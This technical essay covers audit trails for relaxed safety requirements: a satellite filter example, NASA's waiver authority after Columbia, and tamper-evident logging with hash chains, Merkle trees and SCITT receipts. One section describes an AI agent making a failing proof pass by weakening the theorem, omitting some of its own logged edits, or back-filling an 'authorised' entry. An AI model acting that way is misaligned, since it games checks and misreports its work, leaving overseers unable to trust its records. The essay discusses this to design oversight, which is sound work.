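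These fields match the design-time record closely, and they include the responsible person's name, which the aviation guidance doesn't require in an open problem report. PERM-7 would fit into the format like this, with illustrative values:

```
event_id        evt-0412
timestamp       2026-09-14T10:20:00Z
event_type      RiskWaiver
actor           mission safety lead
system          attitude filter
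deployment_id   sat-01
details
  permission    PERM-7
  requirement   COMM-1
  spec_version  7c1e…
  limit         30 degrees, 120 seconds, no open window
  expires       2027-03-31
```

The shared format also includes identifiers for a model and a dataset, two hashes that chain the entries together, and an optional signature. It has no fields for a requirement, a formal clause, the solver's settings or a specification version. The example puts all of these under `details`, which accepts any content. One team might write `requirement`, another might write `req_id` and a third might leave it out, so a program that compared events with permissions would fail on two of the three.

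Ojewale and colleagues propose extending the format with "profiles", which add compulsory fields and rules for a particular sector. One of their examples would require an approval before any deployment. A profile for formal specifications could make the requirement and the specification version compulsory, and require a valid permission for every use of slack. It would also need a new event type for relaxing a safeguard, because their list includes an event for when a safeguard acts (`GuardrailTriggered`) but none for when one is relaxed.

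Ojewale and colleagues have released a small open-source Python library that demonstrates the format. It records training runs, datasets and requests to a deployed model, and people enter approvals and waivers at a command line. A configuration file determines which fields those people have to fill in, so a team could make the requirement's identifier compulsory without changing the library's code. Ojewale and colleagues describe the library as a proof of concept and leave to future research how developers, auditors and regulators would use such a trail, and whether it would change anyone's behaviour.

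Some newer designs come closer to what a formal specification needs. *ClinGuard* (2026), a governance framework for AI agents that coordinate clinical care, records the identifiers and versions of the policies applied to each decision in a ledger entry. The entry also contains hashes of the information the agent retrieved, the action it proposed and a second component's critique. An investigator could use these hashes to confirm that a saved copy of the proposal matches the one the second component reviewed.

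Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail shows the order of events without showing that one caused another. If a bank changes its chatbot's prompt on Monday and a customer gets bad advice on Tuesday, the trail can't establish that the new prompt caused it. A formal specification allows a somewhat stronger conclusion. For the satellite, an engineer can take the logged state at 1,096 seconds, load version `7c1e…`, and calculate whether any command would have met all six constraints. If one would have, the filter gave up the antenna's position needlessly. If none would have, then according to the satellite model in use, some relaxation was unavoidable at that moment. The engineer can then replay earlier seconds to find the last point when a different command would have avoided the conflict.

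## How can a record show on whose authority a requirement was relaxed?

The satellite's design-time record gives "mission safety lead, decision 2026-014" as the authority for letting the antenna turn away from the Earth. Before relying on that line, an investigator would have to establish who performed the step, whose key signed the log entry, who approved the relaxation, and whether that person had the right to approve it. If the log stores only one name or one signature, readers will tend to assume that name or signature covers all four.

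### What a valid signature settles

Suppose that in November 2026 the operator wants to let the antenna turn 45 degrees past its limit instead of 30. A contractor's engineer edits the permission. The safety lead is on leave, so her deputy agrees by email, although his letter of delegation covers only relaxations of up to 30 degrees. The build server then writes the log entry, fills in the approver from a template and signs the entry with its own key.

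| Question | What happened | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| Who performed the step? | The contractor's engineer | The login name on the build job |
| Whose key signed the entry? | The build server's | A valid signature from the build server's key |
| Who approved the relaxation? | The deputy | "Mission safety lead" |
| Who had the right to approve it? | The safety lead, but not her deputy | Nothing |

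The signature is valid, which shows that someone with access to the server's key signed this exact wording and that nobody has altered it since. But the entry's statement about the approver is still false. The signature also doesn't identify a person, because anyone who can run a job on the server can make it sign an entry.

The deputy could have signed the approval with his own key. If only he controlled that key, the signature would show that he approved the change. The reader would still need his letter of delegation to learn that he lacked the authority to approve 45 degrees.

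### Defaults that nobody chose

Somebody decided to relax the requirement in that example, but when a default relaxes it, there may be no decision to find. The developers of MATLAB's control toolbox, for instance, made output limits soft by default without knowing about the satellite, and the engineer who typed in a temperature limit may never have looked at that setting. The team has three ways to fill in the authority field.

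When a tool's default setting relaxes a requirement, the record can name whoever accepted the tool's configuration. This takes little effort and gives every entry a name. But the engineer accepted the configuration as a whole, and the entry would make that look like a decision about one safety limit. After an accident, it would lead investigators to someone who didn't know there was anything to decide and who probably had no right to decide it.

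The team can instead write "unauthorised", which is accurate and doesn't hold up any work. But if a configuration has 200 untouched settings, every build will add 200 such entries, and people will stop reading them. The label is useful only if the team limits it to settings that affect an approved requirement and gives someone a deadline for resolving each one.

The last option is to block the build until an authorised person signs. Only this option makes someone decide whether to accept the default before the system runs, but it takes the most time. It also works only for settings that the build script checks, so if a new release of the toolbox relaxes another limit, a script written for the old release will not block the build. An engineer who is late for a deadline may also find a signatory who will approve any request.

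The best approach is probably to stop the build when a default would soften an approved safety limit, and to log any such default found later as unauthorised. The record should still name the engineer who accepted the configuration, but under "performed by".

### What NASA did after Columbia

Software can check whether someone has the right to approve a relaxed requirement only if the organisation has decided who holds that right. NASA had to revisit that decision after the space shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed NASA's organisation as much as the foam that had struck the shuttle. The board thought it crucial to separate programme managers, who have to care about cost and schedule, from the people who own the technical requirements and can waive them. Warwick, reporting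 for FlightGlobal, quoted board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

The board also found that one official held four roles across a NASA centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters, and was supposed to assess his own activities independently. If he had signed a log once in each role, a reader who saw only job titles would have counted four approvals.

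The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority responsible for technical requirements and all waivers to them. It would be the only body able to waive technical standards. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or programme cost.

NASA set out its version of technical authority in *NPR 7120.5D*, a directive of March 2007. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, the arrangement covers all space flight programmes, not just the shuttle, and has separate authorities for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health. Each holder is funded from outside the project and needs a formal delegation that traces back to the NASA Administrator.

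A project can waive requirements that it set for itself, although the board wanted only these technical authorities to grant waivers. NASA gives the example of a pressure tank. An agency rule requires a safety factor of N, but the project chooses N + m because it has doubts about a new technology. The project can later drop the extra m without outside approval, but it needs a technical authority's approval to go below N.

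A solver's penalty weight would normally count as a derived requirement both at NASA and under DO-178C. In avionics, the weight would go to the safety engineers. NASA's rules would let the project's own board change it unless the change made the system fail a higher-level requirement, which may be hard to predict with a solver.

Technical authorities sit on those project boards and can record a dissenting opinion. The dispute goes up both chains of command, if necessary to the Administrator. The project manager may go ahead at risk in the meantime, but the next level up in both chains must know beforehand. NASA also tried to prevent people from approving their own work. Its *Technical Authority Process* allows an engineering authority to also serve as a project's systems engineering manager, but not to have the final say on a board that waives requirements.

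NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018) records a later internal proposal to narrow the arrangement's scope. After receiving comments, the agency's Mission Support Council kept the existing scope and the separate funding, and chose to clarify roles and improve the dissent process. NASA's *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan* (2018) reports that the council approved a plan for these changes that September.

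More recent directives still require a formal decision to relax a requirement. NASA's *NPR 8715.3E*, which replaced a safety directive of December 2021, makes every requirement binding "unless relief is formally granted". Revision C of NASA's software engineering rules requires a technical authority's signed approval for any tailoring of the requirements.

One NASA centre also checked whether the approver had the authority to grant a waiver, separately from whether the waiver was justified. Under NASA's *Waivers and Deviations to Technical Requirements and Standards* (2021), which was due to expire in December 2025, staff sent a copy of every waiver to the centre's Chief Engineer, who verified that the right person had granted it. A similar check at the satellite's operator would have caught the deputy's email.

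### Delegations that a program can check

A team can build a similar chain of authority in software. A role credential is a signed statement that a certain key belongs to the holder of a certain role between certain dates. A delegation is a signed statement in which one role passes part of its authority to another. For the satellite, there might be two delegations (all values are illustrative):

| Delegation | From | To | Scope | Valid |
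|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Project board | Mission safety lead | Communication requirement, up to 60 degrees past the limit | 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2027 |
| D2 | Mission safety lead | Deputy | Communication requirement, up to 30 degrees past the limit | 1 to 30 November 2026 |

Let *S<sub>i</sub>* be the set of relaxations that delegation *i* allows and *T<sub>i</sub>* the period in which it is valid. An approver at the end of a chain of *n* delegations has the right to approve relaxation *r* at time *t* only if

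r ∈ S<sub>1</sub> ∩ … ∩ S<sub>n</sub> and t ∈ T<sub>1</sub> ∩ … ∩ T<sub>n</sub>.

The 45-degree request is in *S*<sub>1</sub> but not in *S*<sub>2</sub>, so a program that ran this check would have rejected the deputy's approval. The intersection also stops people from passing on more authority than they have. If the safety lead had written "up to 90 degrees" into D2, the deputy could still have approved no more than 60.

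The program has to use the date of the approval, not the date an investigator runs the check, so the team must archive expired and revoked delegations. The approver should also sign a hash of the complete design-time record. Otherwise, the engineer could get a signature for 30 degrees and attach it to a record that allows 45.

For more dangerous relaxations, a team can require several signers. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board presented the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, as a model. SUBSAFE managers who want to adapt a requirement need approval from both the organisation with final authority over it and the organisation that verifies compliance. In a log, this would mean two signatures from different roles over the same hash. The software also has to check that the signatures come from two people, because one official with several roles could otherwise supply both.

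A log can run all these checks when an entry arrives, but it is safer for it to accept every entry and mark those without a valid approval than to refuse them. The release system should then refuse to load any specification version that contains an unapproved relaxation. A log that refused unapproved entries would lose the ones an investigator most needs. When the satellite's solver failed at 1,542 seconds, for example, nobody had approved letting the filter pass unfiltered commands, so such a log would have no record of the event. Relaxations in orbit also can't wait for a signature, because the filter has one second to produce a command.

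### When an AI agent edits the specification

If someone asks an AI agent to make a failing proof pass, the agent may do so by weakening the theorem or adding an assumption. The log can record that the agent made the change, but the authority for the change has to come from a person or an organisation.

Two Internet-Drafts propose formats for recording this. An Internet-Draft is a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards. Both are proposals by individuals and have no status as standards.

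Toraman, in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, describes a signed receipt for each action an agent takes, in a format that fits SCITT, an architecture for shared logs. The receipt has fields for the agent, the principal it acted for, the rule and verdict that governed the action, and any approval. For a relaxed requirement, these fields give less than their names suggest:

- The principal is a category (human, service, policy or sandbox simulation), so it doesn't identify anyone.
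- The approval consists of a name and a time inside a receipt that the issuer signs. As with the satellite's build server, the signature doesn't show that the named person agreed.
- The receipt identifies a rule, but Toraman leaves the hash of the policy to a companion document. An investigator couldn't tell from the receipt which version of the rule applied.

A receipt with "policy" as the principal and an empty approval field would be valid. It would also be accurate for many edits by agents, because a standing rule allowed the edit and no person looked at it. A log service that follows the draft checks a receipt's signature and format before accepting it, but doesn't check whether anyone approved the action.

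Toraman acknowledges that even the agent's name in a receipt is only a label that the signer supplies, unless the reader also has a separate list that ties each agent to its keys. Toraman also forbids presenting a receipt as evidence that the policy was adequate or that the recorded inputs were true.

For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, the draft *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) requires a record of the authorisation before an agent changes anything outside itself, such as a configuration, and a second record of the result. Sharif recommends that a separate component, such as a gateway, write the records at all but the two lowest of the draft's five trust levels, because an agent that logs its own edits could leave some out.

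These rules would make it harder for an agent to weaken a clause and add an "authorised" entry after the proof has passed. But whoever writes the record also fills in the field for whether it came first. The draft makes a timestamp from an outside service optional, and without one a reader has to trust that the writer filled in that field correctly.

When one agent passes work to another, the draft calls for recording the second agent's identity and trust level and a hash of the task. An investigator would need the task itself, because an agent told to "get the proof to pass" has much more freedom to change the theorem than one told to "prove this theorem as written".

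Sharif also recommends using a pseudonym or a role to identify a human who overrides an agent. This protects privacy, but the person who is mission safety lead in March may not hold that role in November. The organisation therefore needs a dated list that links roles to people, which it can keep confidential until an investigator asks for it.

### The people whose requirement gave way

Under NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, the organisations that agreed to a requirement must normally also agree to its waiver, and the next level of management must be told about waivers that could affect it. But a requirement often protects people who don't work on the system. Someone who lives under a drone's flight path, for example, usually hasn't agreed to any requirement and may never learn that a limit on noise or altitude was relaxed.

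*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* proposes a ledger that would give such people a representative, called a steward. In the paper's worked example, people at a workshop notice that an AI tool's images of a waterfront promenade leave out continuous wheelchair-accessible paths. The steward records this, and the maintainers change the tool and link the change to a repeatable test. When version 2 fails the test that version 1 passed, the steward issues a "capability voucher", which pauses image generation until the maintainers fix the problem and the test passes again.

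The same links could help with relaxed requirements. If the specification links an altitude limit to the residents who asked for it, the software can notify their steward when someone proposes to relax it, and the steward can contest the change before release. This works only if the link exists, and the paper names selective linking by maintainers as a primary risk. To counter this, stewards could co-sign changes or block deployment of any change that lacks a linked test and its result. A voucher also has force only inside an organisation that has agreed to honour it.

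There is little evidence so far about how this would work. The paper examines public documents from four urban AI projects. The documents for three projects only partly described how people's contributions had changed the system, and those for the fourth didn't describe it at all. The paper reports that sample entries fit the ledger's format, but nobody has yet tested the ledger in a live public service.

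### Blame and rubber stamps

Requiring a named person to sign may change behaviour for the worse. If a signature makes engineers answerable for an accident, their safest course is to leave defaults alone and file no entry. A log full of names would also make it easier for an investigation to stop too early. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board warned that many investigations identify the part that broke, find the person most closely connected with it, and stop there.

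Approvers may also sign whatever they are sent. The board described shuttle safety staff who could either rubber-stamp the programme's decisions or try to win an argument in meetings where the other side almost always had more information. It also quoted a 1988 review that found few consistent criteria for granting waivers. According to that review, the written justifications seemed biased towards proving the design safe.

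Leaving the names out wouldn't solve either problem. Investigators would still look for someone responsible, and in the satellite example the easiest person to find is the contractor's engineer, whose login is on the build job. A record that listed the four roles separately would show that he acted on the deputy's approval. It would also help investigators ask more useful questions, such as why the template named the wrong approver and why nothing compared the request with the deputy's delegation.

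Rubber-stamping is easier to detect when the log includes refusals and the times of each request and decision. A safety lead who has approved 400 requests in a row, typically within 20 seconds, can't have examined them. The organisation can then send her fewer requests and tell her what to consider. An older version of NASA's software rules listed six things for a technical authority to weigh before granting a waiver, including possible effects on health and safety. It also helps if asking for relief from a requirement carries no stigma. NASA describes such requests as an "expected and accepted" part of setting requirements.

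Approvers also need enough independence to refuse. The board pointed to the Aerospace Corporation, which verifies launches for the US Air Force and faces no cost or schedule pressure. Air Force launches had a failure rate of 2.9 per cent, against 14.6 per cent for commercial ones. The two groups may also have differed in their rockets, payloads and budgets, so we can't attribute the whole gap to independent approval.

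Reorganisation may not be enough either. Reviewers whose comments SpaceRef published judged that NASA's leaders had concentrated on the 15 recommendations they had to meet before the shuttle could fly again and had missed chances to address the behaviour behind the accident. For the independent technical authority, those 15 required only a detailed plan.

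## How does a log make later alteration detectable?

A log can't reliably show who approved a relaxation if someone can change the approver's name after an accident. Software can't stop a person with full control of a computer from editing its files, but cryptography can make the edit detectable to anyone who kept a short piece of data from before the edit.

### Hashes and signatures

The satellite's specification version was a hash, a short string that in practice changes whenever its input does. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces a 32-byte string. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, called a collision, or to work back from a hash to an unknown input. Tamper evidence also depends on both being impractical.

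Computing a hash requires no secret, so if the satellite's operator stores each record's hash beside the record, someone who edits the record can replace the old hash with a new one. This no longer works if a copy of the hash exists somewhere the editor cannot change it, because the edited record would need to have the same hash as the original.

A digital signature requires a secret private key, which the signer keeps, and a matching public key, which the signer publishes. Software computes the signature from the private key and the message's hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the private key's holder signed exactly that message. An edited record needs a new signature, which an insider with the private key can produce but an outsider can't.

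### A chain of three records

A hash chain links the entries of a log so that each hash depends on everything before it. If *e<sub>i</sub>* is entry number *i*, then

h<sub>i</sub> = H(h<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ e<sub>i</sub>),

where H is the hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data and *h*<sub>0</sub> is a fixed starting value. Here are three of the satellite's relaxation records, with illustrative, shortened hashes:

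| Entry | Content | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| e<sub>1</sub> | PERM-7 granted: up to 30 degrees past the limit for 120 seconds | h<sub>1</sub> = `a3f1…` |
| e<sub>2</sub> | Slack used under PERM-7; antenna at most 97 degrees from Earth | h<sub>2</sub> = `58cd…` |
| e<sub>3</sub> | Solver failed at 1,542 s; command sent unfiltered; no permission | h<sub>3</sub> = `e07b…` |

Suppose an employee changes 97 to 89 in *e*<sub>2</sub> so that the antenna appears to be within its 90-degree limit. A reader who recomputes the hash from `a3f1…` and the edited entry gets `c914…`, which doesn't match the stored `58cd…`. If the employee replaces the stored value with `c914…`, the next hash no longer matches, because hashing `c914…` with the unchanged *e*<sub>3</sub> gives `2d66…` instead of `e07b…`.

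The employee can also replace that value. The file then passes every check a reader can make from the file alone, even if the employee has rewritten three million entries. Signing the hashes doesn't help if the employee can use the signing key.

A hash that someone else recorded before the rewrite can expose it. If a regulator had written down `e07b…`, the new chain's final hash would not match. A regulator who had written down only `a3f1…` would notice nothing, because the employee changed nothing up to that point. Each outside copy of a hash therefore protects only the entries up to its own position.

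The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues proposed for language models chains its entries with hashes, so the same condition applies. A company that keeps the trail and every copy of its hashes can rewrite both.

### Keys that the machine destroys

A satellite can't send every entry to the ground immediately, and an intruder might take it over between contacts. Schneier and Kelsey (1998) designed a log for this situation in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. Their method is now called forward security because entries the machine wrote before a break-in stay protected afterwards.

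The method uses a message authentication code (MAC), a short code that software computes from a message and a secret key. Only someone with the same key can produce or check the code. In outline, the satellite works as follows:

1. At the start, it shares a secret key *A*<sub>0</sub> with a trusted machine on the ground.
2. For each entry *j*, it extends the hash chain and stores a MAC of the new chain value, computed with the key *A<sub>j</sub>*.
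3. It computes the next key, *A*<sub>j+1</sub>, as a hash of *A<sub>j</sub>*, and erases *A<sub>j</sub>*.

Suppose the intruder takes control at 1,200 seconds, after the antenna has turned too far. He finds the current key, but he can't recover earlier ones because the hash is one-way. Without them, he can change 97 to 89 and recompute the whole chain but can't compute the matching MACs. At the next contact, the ground station derives every key from *A*<sub>0</sub> and finds that the MACs don't match.

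Deleting entries doesn't help an attacker either. If he cuts off the last ten, he would need a key that the satellite has already erased to write the next valid entry. Schneier and Kelsey also guard against deletion of the entire log. The satellite registers each new log with the trusted machine and writes a special final entry when it closes the log, so the trusted machine knows that a log should exist and whether it has ended properly.

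The protection ends at the break-in. When the solver fails at 1,542 seconds, the intruder can omit the entry or write a false one with a valid code. He may also forge the entry that the satellite was writing as he took over, if it hadn't yet erased that entry's key. More frequent contact with the ground shortens the period at risk, and Schneier and Kelsey call this a "knob" that the designer can adjust, even while the system is running.

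The protection also depends on the satellite erasing its old keys, which a memory backup could preserve. The ground station must be trusted too, because anyone who knows *A*<sub>0</sub> can compute every later key and forge the complete log. Jason Holt later replaced the shared keys with digital signatures, so that a reader could check entries without being able to forge them. Another condition remained, which Kelsey stated in a message quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006): such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

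Forward security therefore suits an operator that wants to protect its satellite's log from intruders, but it is much less useful to a regulator who suspects the operator.

### A tree over eight records

A regulator could use a hash chain to check whether the operator has altered the log, but the work grows with the log's length. To confirm that one old record is still in place, the regulator needs every later entry, or at least its hash, up to the hash value it trusts. With a Merkle tree, the regulator needs only a few hashes.

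Take eight relaxation records, *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r*<sub>8</sub>. The log hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until a single value, the root, remains:

```
                      root
                 /            \
            t1234              t5678
           /     \            /     \
        t12       t34      t56       t78
        / \       / \      / \       / \
      t1   t2   t3   t4  t5   t6   t7   t8
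      |    |    |    |   |    |    |    |
      r1   r2   r3   r4  r5   r6   r7   r8
```

For example, *t*<sub>3</sub> = H(0 ‖ r<sub>3</sub>), *t*<sub>34</sub> = H(1 ‖ t<sub>3</sub> ‖ t<sub>4</sub>), and the root is H(1 ‖ t<sub>1234</sub> ‖ t<sub>5678</sub>). The leading 0 marks a record and the leading 1 marks a pair of hashes, so nobody can pass off two joined hashes as a record. The log's operator then signs the root together with the number of entries, and this signed statement is called a checkpoint.

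Let *r*<sub>3</sub> be the record of the solver failure. To prove that it is in the log, the operator supplies the record, its position and three hashes: *t*<sub>4</sub>, *t*<sub>12</sub> and *t*<sub>5678</sub>. This is an inclusion proof. The regulator, who holds the checkpoint, computes

- t<sub>3</sub> from the record itself,
- t<sub>34</sub> from t<sub>3</sub> and t<sub>4</sub>,
- t<sub>1234</sub> from t<sub>12</sub> and t<sub>34</sub>,
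- the root from t<sub>1234</sub> and t<sub>5678</sub>.

If the result equals the root in the checkpoint, the record is the one the operator committed to. To substitute a different record, the operator would have to find a collision somewhere along that path. The regulator makes this check without seeing the other seven records.

Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A tree of 20 levels can hold 2<sup>20</sup> (1,048,576) entries, so a proof for one entry in a log of a million needs about 20 hashes. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof is about 640 bytes.

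The other kind of proof compares two checkpoints. Suppose the regulator received a checkpoint when the log had four entries and another when it had eight. The older root was *t*<sub>1234</sub>. The operator now has to show that the new tree begins with the same four records, and a single hash, *t*<sub>5678</sub>, is enough. The regulator computes

H(1 ‖ old root ‖ t<sub>5678</sub>)

and compares it with the new root. If the operator had altered *r*<sub>3</sub> in the meantime, the left half of the new tree would have a different hash, and no value of *t*<sub>5678</sub> that anyone could practically find would make the two sides match.

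This consistency proof is short because the old tree has four entries, a power of two, so it is exactly one branch of the new tree. If the log grows from three entries to eight, the operator has to send four hashes (*t*<sub>3</sub>, *t*<sub>4</sub>, *t*<sub>12</sub> and *t*<sub>5678</sub>). The regulator rebuilds the old root from *t*<sub>12</sub> and *t*<sub>3</sub>, and the new root from all four.

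### What an earlier checkpoint guarantees

A reader who holds a genuine checkpoint for *n* entries and later receives one for *m* entries, where *m* is at least *n*, can ask the operator for a consistency proof, which shows that the first *n* entries are the same in both. Unless someone has found a collision in the hash function, an operator that has changed, removed or reordered any of those entries can't produce a valid proof, so the reader will detect the change. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, call this agreement on the earlier entries "historical consistency".

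The guarantee covers only edits made after the reader obtained a checkpoint that includes the record. Suppose the satellite's operator sends the regulator a checkpoint on the first of each month, and the log receives the record of the solver failure on 12 October. If someone edits that record on 20 October, the regulator has no checkpoint that covers it, and the November checkpoint will commit to the edited version. If the edit happens on 5 November, the next consistency check fails. Sending a checkpoint every hour would shorten the unprotected period from weeks to an hour, and each checkpoint would take perhaps a hundred bytes.

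A failed check shows that the operator can't account for the history it once signed, but not which record changed, who changed it or what it used to contain. An operator that lost part of its log in a disk failure would fail in the same way. The regulator can't recover the lost text from a 32-byte root, so somebody has to keep full copies too. With an old copy and the altered log, software can find a changed record by comparing the two trees from the root down and following the branch where the hashes differ. In a log of a million entries, that takes about 20 steps for one changed record.

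### An untrusted logger and its auditors

Crosby and Wallach built a complete system on this idea, designed for a logging service that may be dishonest from the start. Clients create events and send them to the logger, which stores them and returns a signed root, called a commitment. Auditors collect commitments and demand proofs. At least one auditor has to be honest, but neither clients nor auditors need much storage.

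In the satellite example, the filter's ground software would be a client, the operator's log server would be the logger, and the regulator could be an auditor. When the log server accepts the record of the solver failure, the ground software has to pass the returned commitment to an auditor immediately. From then on, the software and the log server can't hide the record even if the operator orders them to. Crosby and Wallach require trust in the client only while it inserts the event.

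Crosby and Wallach's central argument is that a log is tamper-evident only if somebody audits it. Whoever controls the logger can safely rewrite the events behind a commitment if they know that nobody will compare that commitment with a later one. Every commitment therefore needs some chance of being audited. Auditors can check a random sample, because regular tampering would soon be caught. Another option is to make commitments public. Crosby and Wallach cite Surety, a timestamping company that printed its latest hash in a newspaper once a week.

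To measure the cost, they collected four million log messages from their department's servers and replayed them 20 times, which gave a log of 80 million events. On one core of a 2.4 GHz desktop processor, they measured the following:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Adding events, with a signature for each | 1,750 per second |
| Adding events, with signing moved to other hardware | 10,500 per second |
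| Inclusion proofs for recent events, held in memory | 8,600 per second |
| Inclusion proofs for random events, read from disk | 32 per second |
| Size of a proof for a random event | about 3 kilobytes |
| Size of the equivalent proof with a hash chain | about 800 megabytes |

Signing took up 83 per cent of the time needed to add an event. Crosby and Wallach estimated that signing only one root in 16 would raise the rate to about 17,000 events per second, since a later signed root also covers the earlier entries. Even the slowest insertion rate, 1,750 events per second, would usually be enough for relaxation records, since a thousand satellites each writing one entry per second would stay below it.

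The figures date from 2009, and the prototype used SHA-1 and 1,024-bit DSA signatures, neither of which a new system should adopt. In their slides, Crosby and Wallach recommended stronger algorithms and reported that the replacement signatures were 66 per cent faster and the replacement hash 33 per cent slower. The comparison between 3 kilobytes and 800 megabytes would be the same on any hardware, because it depends on how the data is structured.

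An investigator is likely to want a list of the logged relaxations that had no permission, and can also get this from Crosby and Wallach's tree. The client flags the record of each such relaxation when adding it to the log, and a node above the records gets the flag if either of its children has it. The log includes the flags in its hashes. If only *r*<sub>3</sub> is flagged among the eight records, the log server returns *r*<sub>3</sub> with the hashes and flags of *t*<sub>4</sub>, *t*<sub>12</sub> and *t*<sub>5678</sub>. The investigator can see that none of these omitted branches has a flag, so the list is complete. This works only if the client flagged its records correctly, and the team has to choose the flags before it starts the log.

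The same flags allow a team to delete routine entries and prove that it deleted nothing else. In one test, Crosby and Wallach deleted 98 per cent of a log, keeping only the events from one server, and could still prove from the remaining tree that each deletion was permitted. An operator whose satellite uses its slack 40 times a day might want to delete routine entries after a few years.

### Certificate Transparency

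The first large public use of these trees was on the web. A browser that connects to a site relies on a certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority states that a public key belongs to that site. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued a false certificate for Google's sites. Google found out after a user in Iran reported a browser warning.

Certificate Transparency, which began at Google, requires certificates to appear in public logs built on Merkle trees. Anyone can read the logs, so a site's owner can check them for certificates for the site that the owner never requested. Chrome has required logging for newly issued certificates since 2018 and rejects those that an authority hasn't logged.

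The logs make it hard to issue a false certificate without leaving evidence that the victim can find, although they don't check whether a certificate is genuine. People who asked for a requirement that was later relaxed could use the same arrangement. If residents had asked for a drone's altitude limit, their representative could watch the log for entries that name that limit instead of relying on the drone's operator to notify them.

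In the original design, a log that accepts a certificate returns a signed timestamp, which is only a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period, usually a day. That delay does little harm for a website, but it matters for safety records. For a satellite whose filter failed at 1,542 seconds, a day's delay in logging the failure would give someone time to decide not to record it.

### SCITT, from signed statement to receipt

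*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea from certificates to any signed statement about a product. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published it in June 2026 as RFC 9943. It defines SCITT, the architecture that Toraman's draft for AI agents builds on. Unlike that draft, RFC 9943 is a Proposed Standard and has IETF consensus. Its examples come from software supply chains and include commit signatures, test results and release approvals.

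Here is how the safety lead's permission for the antenna, PERM-7, would pass through such a system.

**Signed statement.** The safety lead signs the design-time record with her own key. The signature also covers a header that must identify her as the issuer and, in this case, PERM-7 as the subject. If the record is too large or too sensitive to send out, she can sign its hash instead, but the operator must then keep the record itself.

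**Registration policy.** The operator's software submits the statement to a transparency service, which runs the log. The service checks the signature and the required header fields, then applies its registration policy, the set of conditions for accepting a statement. Any field the policy requires must be in the signed header. An operator that wants the service to reject any permission lacking a requirement identifier or a specification version should therefore put both fields in that header.

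The policy is an entry in the log, and the service must apply the most recently logged version. If someone loosens the policy for a week and then restores it, both changes remain on record. A policy can be as simple as accepting every authenticated submission. That would suit relaxation records, because the log should accept unapproved ones too.

The service adds the statement to its log and returns a **receipt**, which contains an inclusion proof and the service's signature over the root. The service must not release the receipt until it has registered the statement, so the receipt proves more than a Certificate Transparency timestamp does. In Birkholz and colleagues' example, the log has eight entries and the proof has three hashes, as in the tree above.

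A companion standard, *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* by Steele, Birkholz and colleagues (2026), defines the format of receipts. A verifier computes the root from the statement and the proof, then checks the service's signature on that root. The receipt normally omits the root. According to Steele and colleagues, this forces the verifier to compute it and prevents a programming error in which software accepts a valid signature on a root unrelated to the statement.

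Verifying a receipt requires only the service's public key and can be done without connecting to the service. The operator's release system could therefore refuse to load a specification version that contains slack unless the permission comes with a receipt. After an accident, an investigator could check the same receipt years later, even if the service had closed.

The run-time records fit the same steps with different entries:

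| SCITT | Permission for slack | One use of slack |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Mission safety lead | The satellite's filter, with its own key |
| Subject | PERM-7 | PERM-7, or the filter when there is no permission |
| Content | Design-time record, or its hash | Run-time record, or its hash |
| Who submits it | The operator's approval software | The ground station, when contact resumes |
| Who checks the receipt | The release system, before loading | An investigator or regulator |

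The architecture allows one issuer per statement. If a relaxation needs approval from two people, each signs a separate statement with the same subject, and the release system checks that both statements have receipts. A later amendment is also a separate statement. When the safety lead extends the limit from 30 to 45 degrees, she registers a new statement about PERM-7, and the old one stays in the log.

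Receipts can also help establish the order of events. Sharif's draft for AI agents relies on the writer of a record to say truthfully whether authorisation came before the action. A transparency service records when it registers each statement, so an outside party can confirm that the permission existed by that time. The order of two log entries does not prove the order of the events they describe. For example, the satellite may have used its slack on Monday and reported it on Wednesday, after the operator had registered an approval on Tuesday. Birkholz and colleagues also warn readers not to assume that statements were registered in the order their issuers signed them.

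A team that adopts SCITT for tamper evidence should look closely at three other points in the standards:

- Receipts have to support inclusion proofs, but support for consistency proofs is optional. Without them, a regulator with an old checkpoint may have to read through the whole log to confirm that its history is unchanged.
- A service whose signing key was stolen can roll its log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts. To a reader who holds a checkpoint from after that point, this looks the same as tampering, so the service has to announce the theft and explain the gap.
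- A receipt reveals how many entries the log had. Steele and colleagues give the example of a log that contains only breach notices, where each receipt shows how many came before it. A supplier that kept a separate log for relaxed requirements would tell each customer the total.

Birkholz and colleagues write that registering an entry "only proves it was produced by an Issuer". The build server's entry could therefore have received a valid receipt even though it named the wrong approver.

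### Git with signed commits

Many teams already keep their specifications in Git, the version control system, which provides some tamper evidence. Git identifies each saved version, or commit, by a hash of its contents. These include the author's name, the date, the message, the hash of the complete set of files and the hash of the previous commit, so the commits form a hash chain. If someone changes a limit in an old commit, that commit and every later one get new identifiers. A signature on a commit covers its contents and, through the earlier hashes, the history before it.

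The weak point is the branch, the name by which people refer to the current version. A branch is only a pointer to one commit, and anyone with enough access to the server can point it at another. Suppose three commits on the main branch contain the satellite's specification:

1. The safety lead approves the six constraints, all hard.
2. An engineer adds slack to the sun-exclusion constraint.
3. The engineer removes it again after a sensor is damaged.

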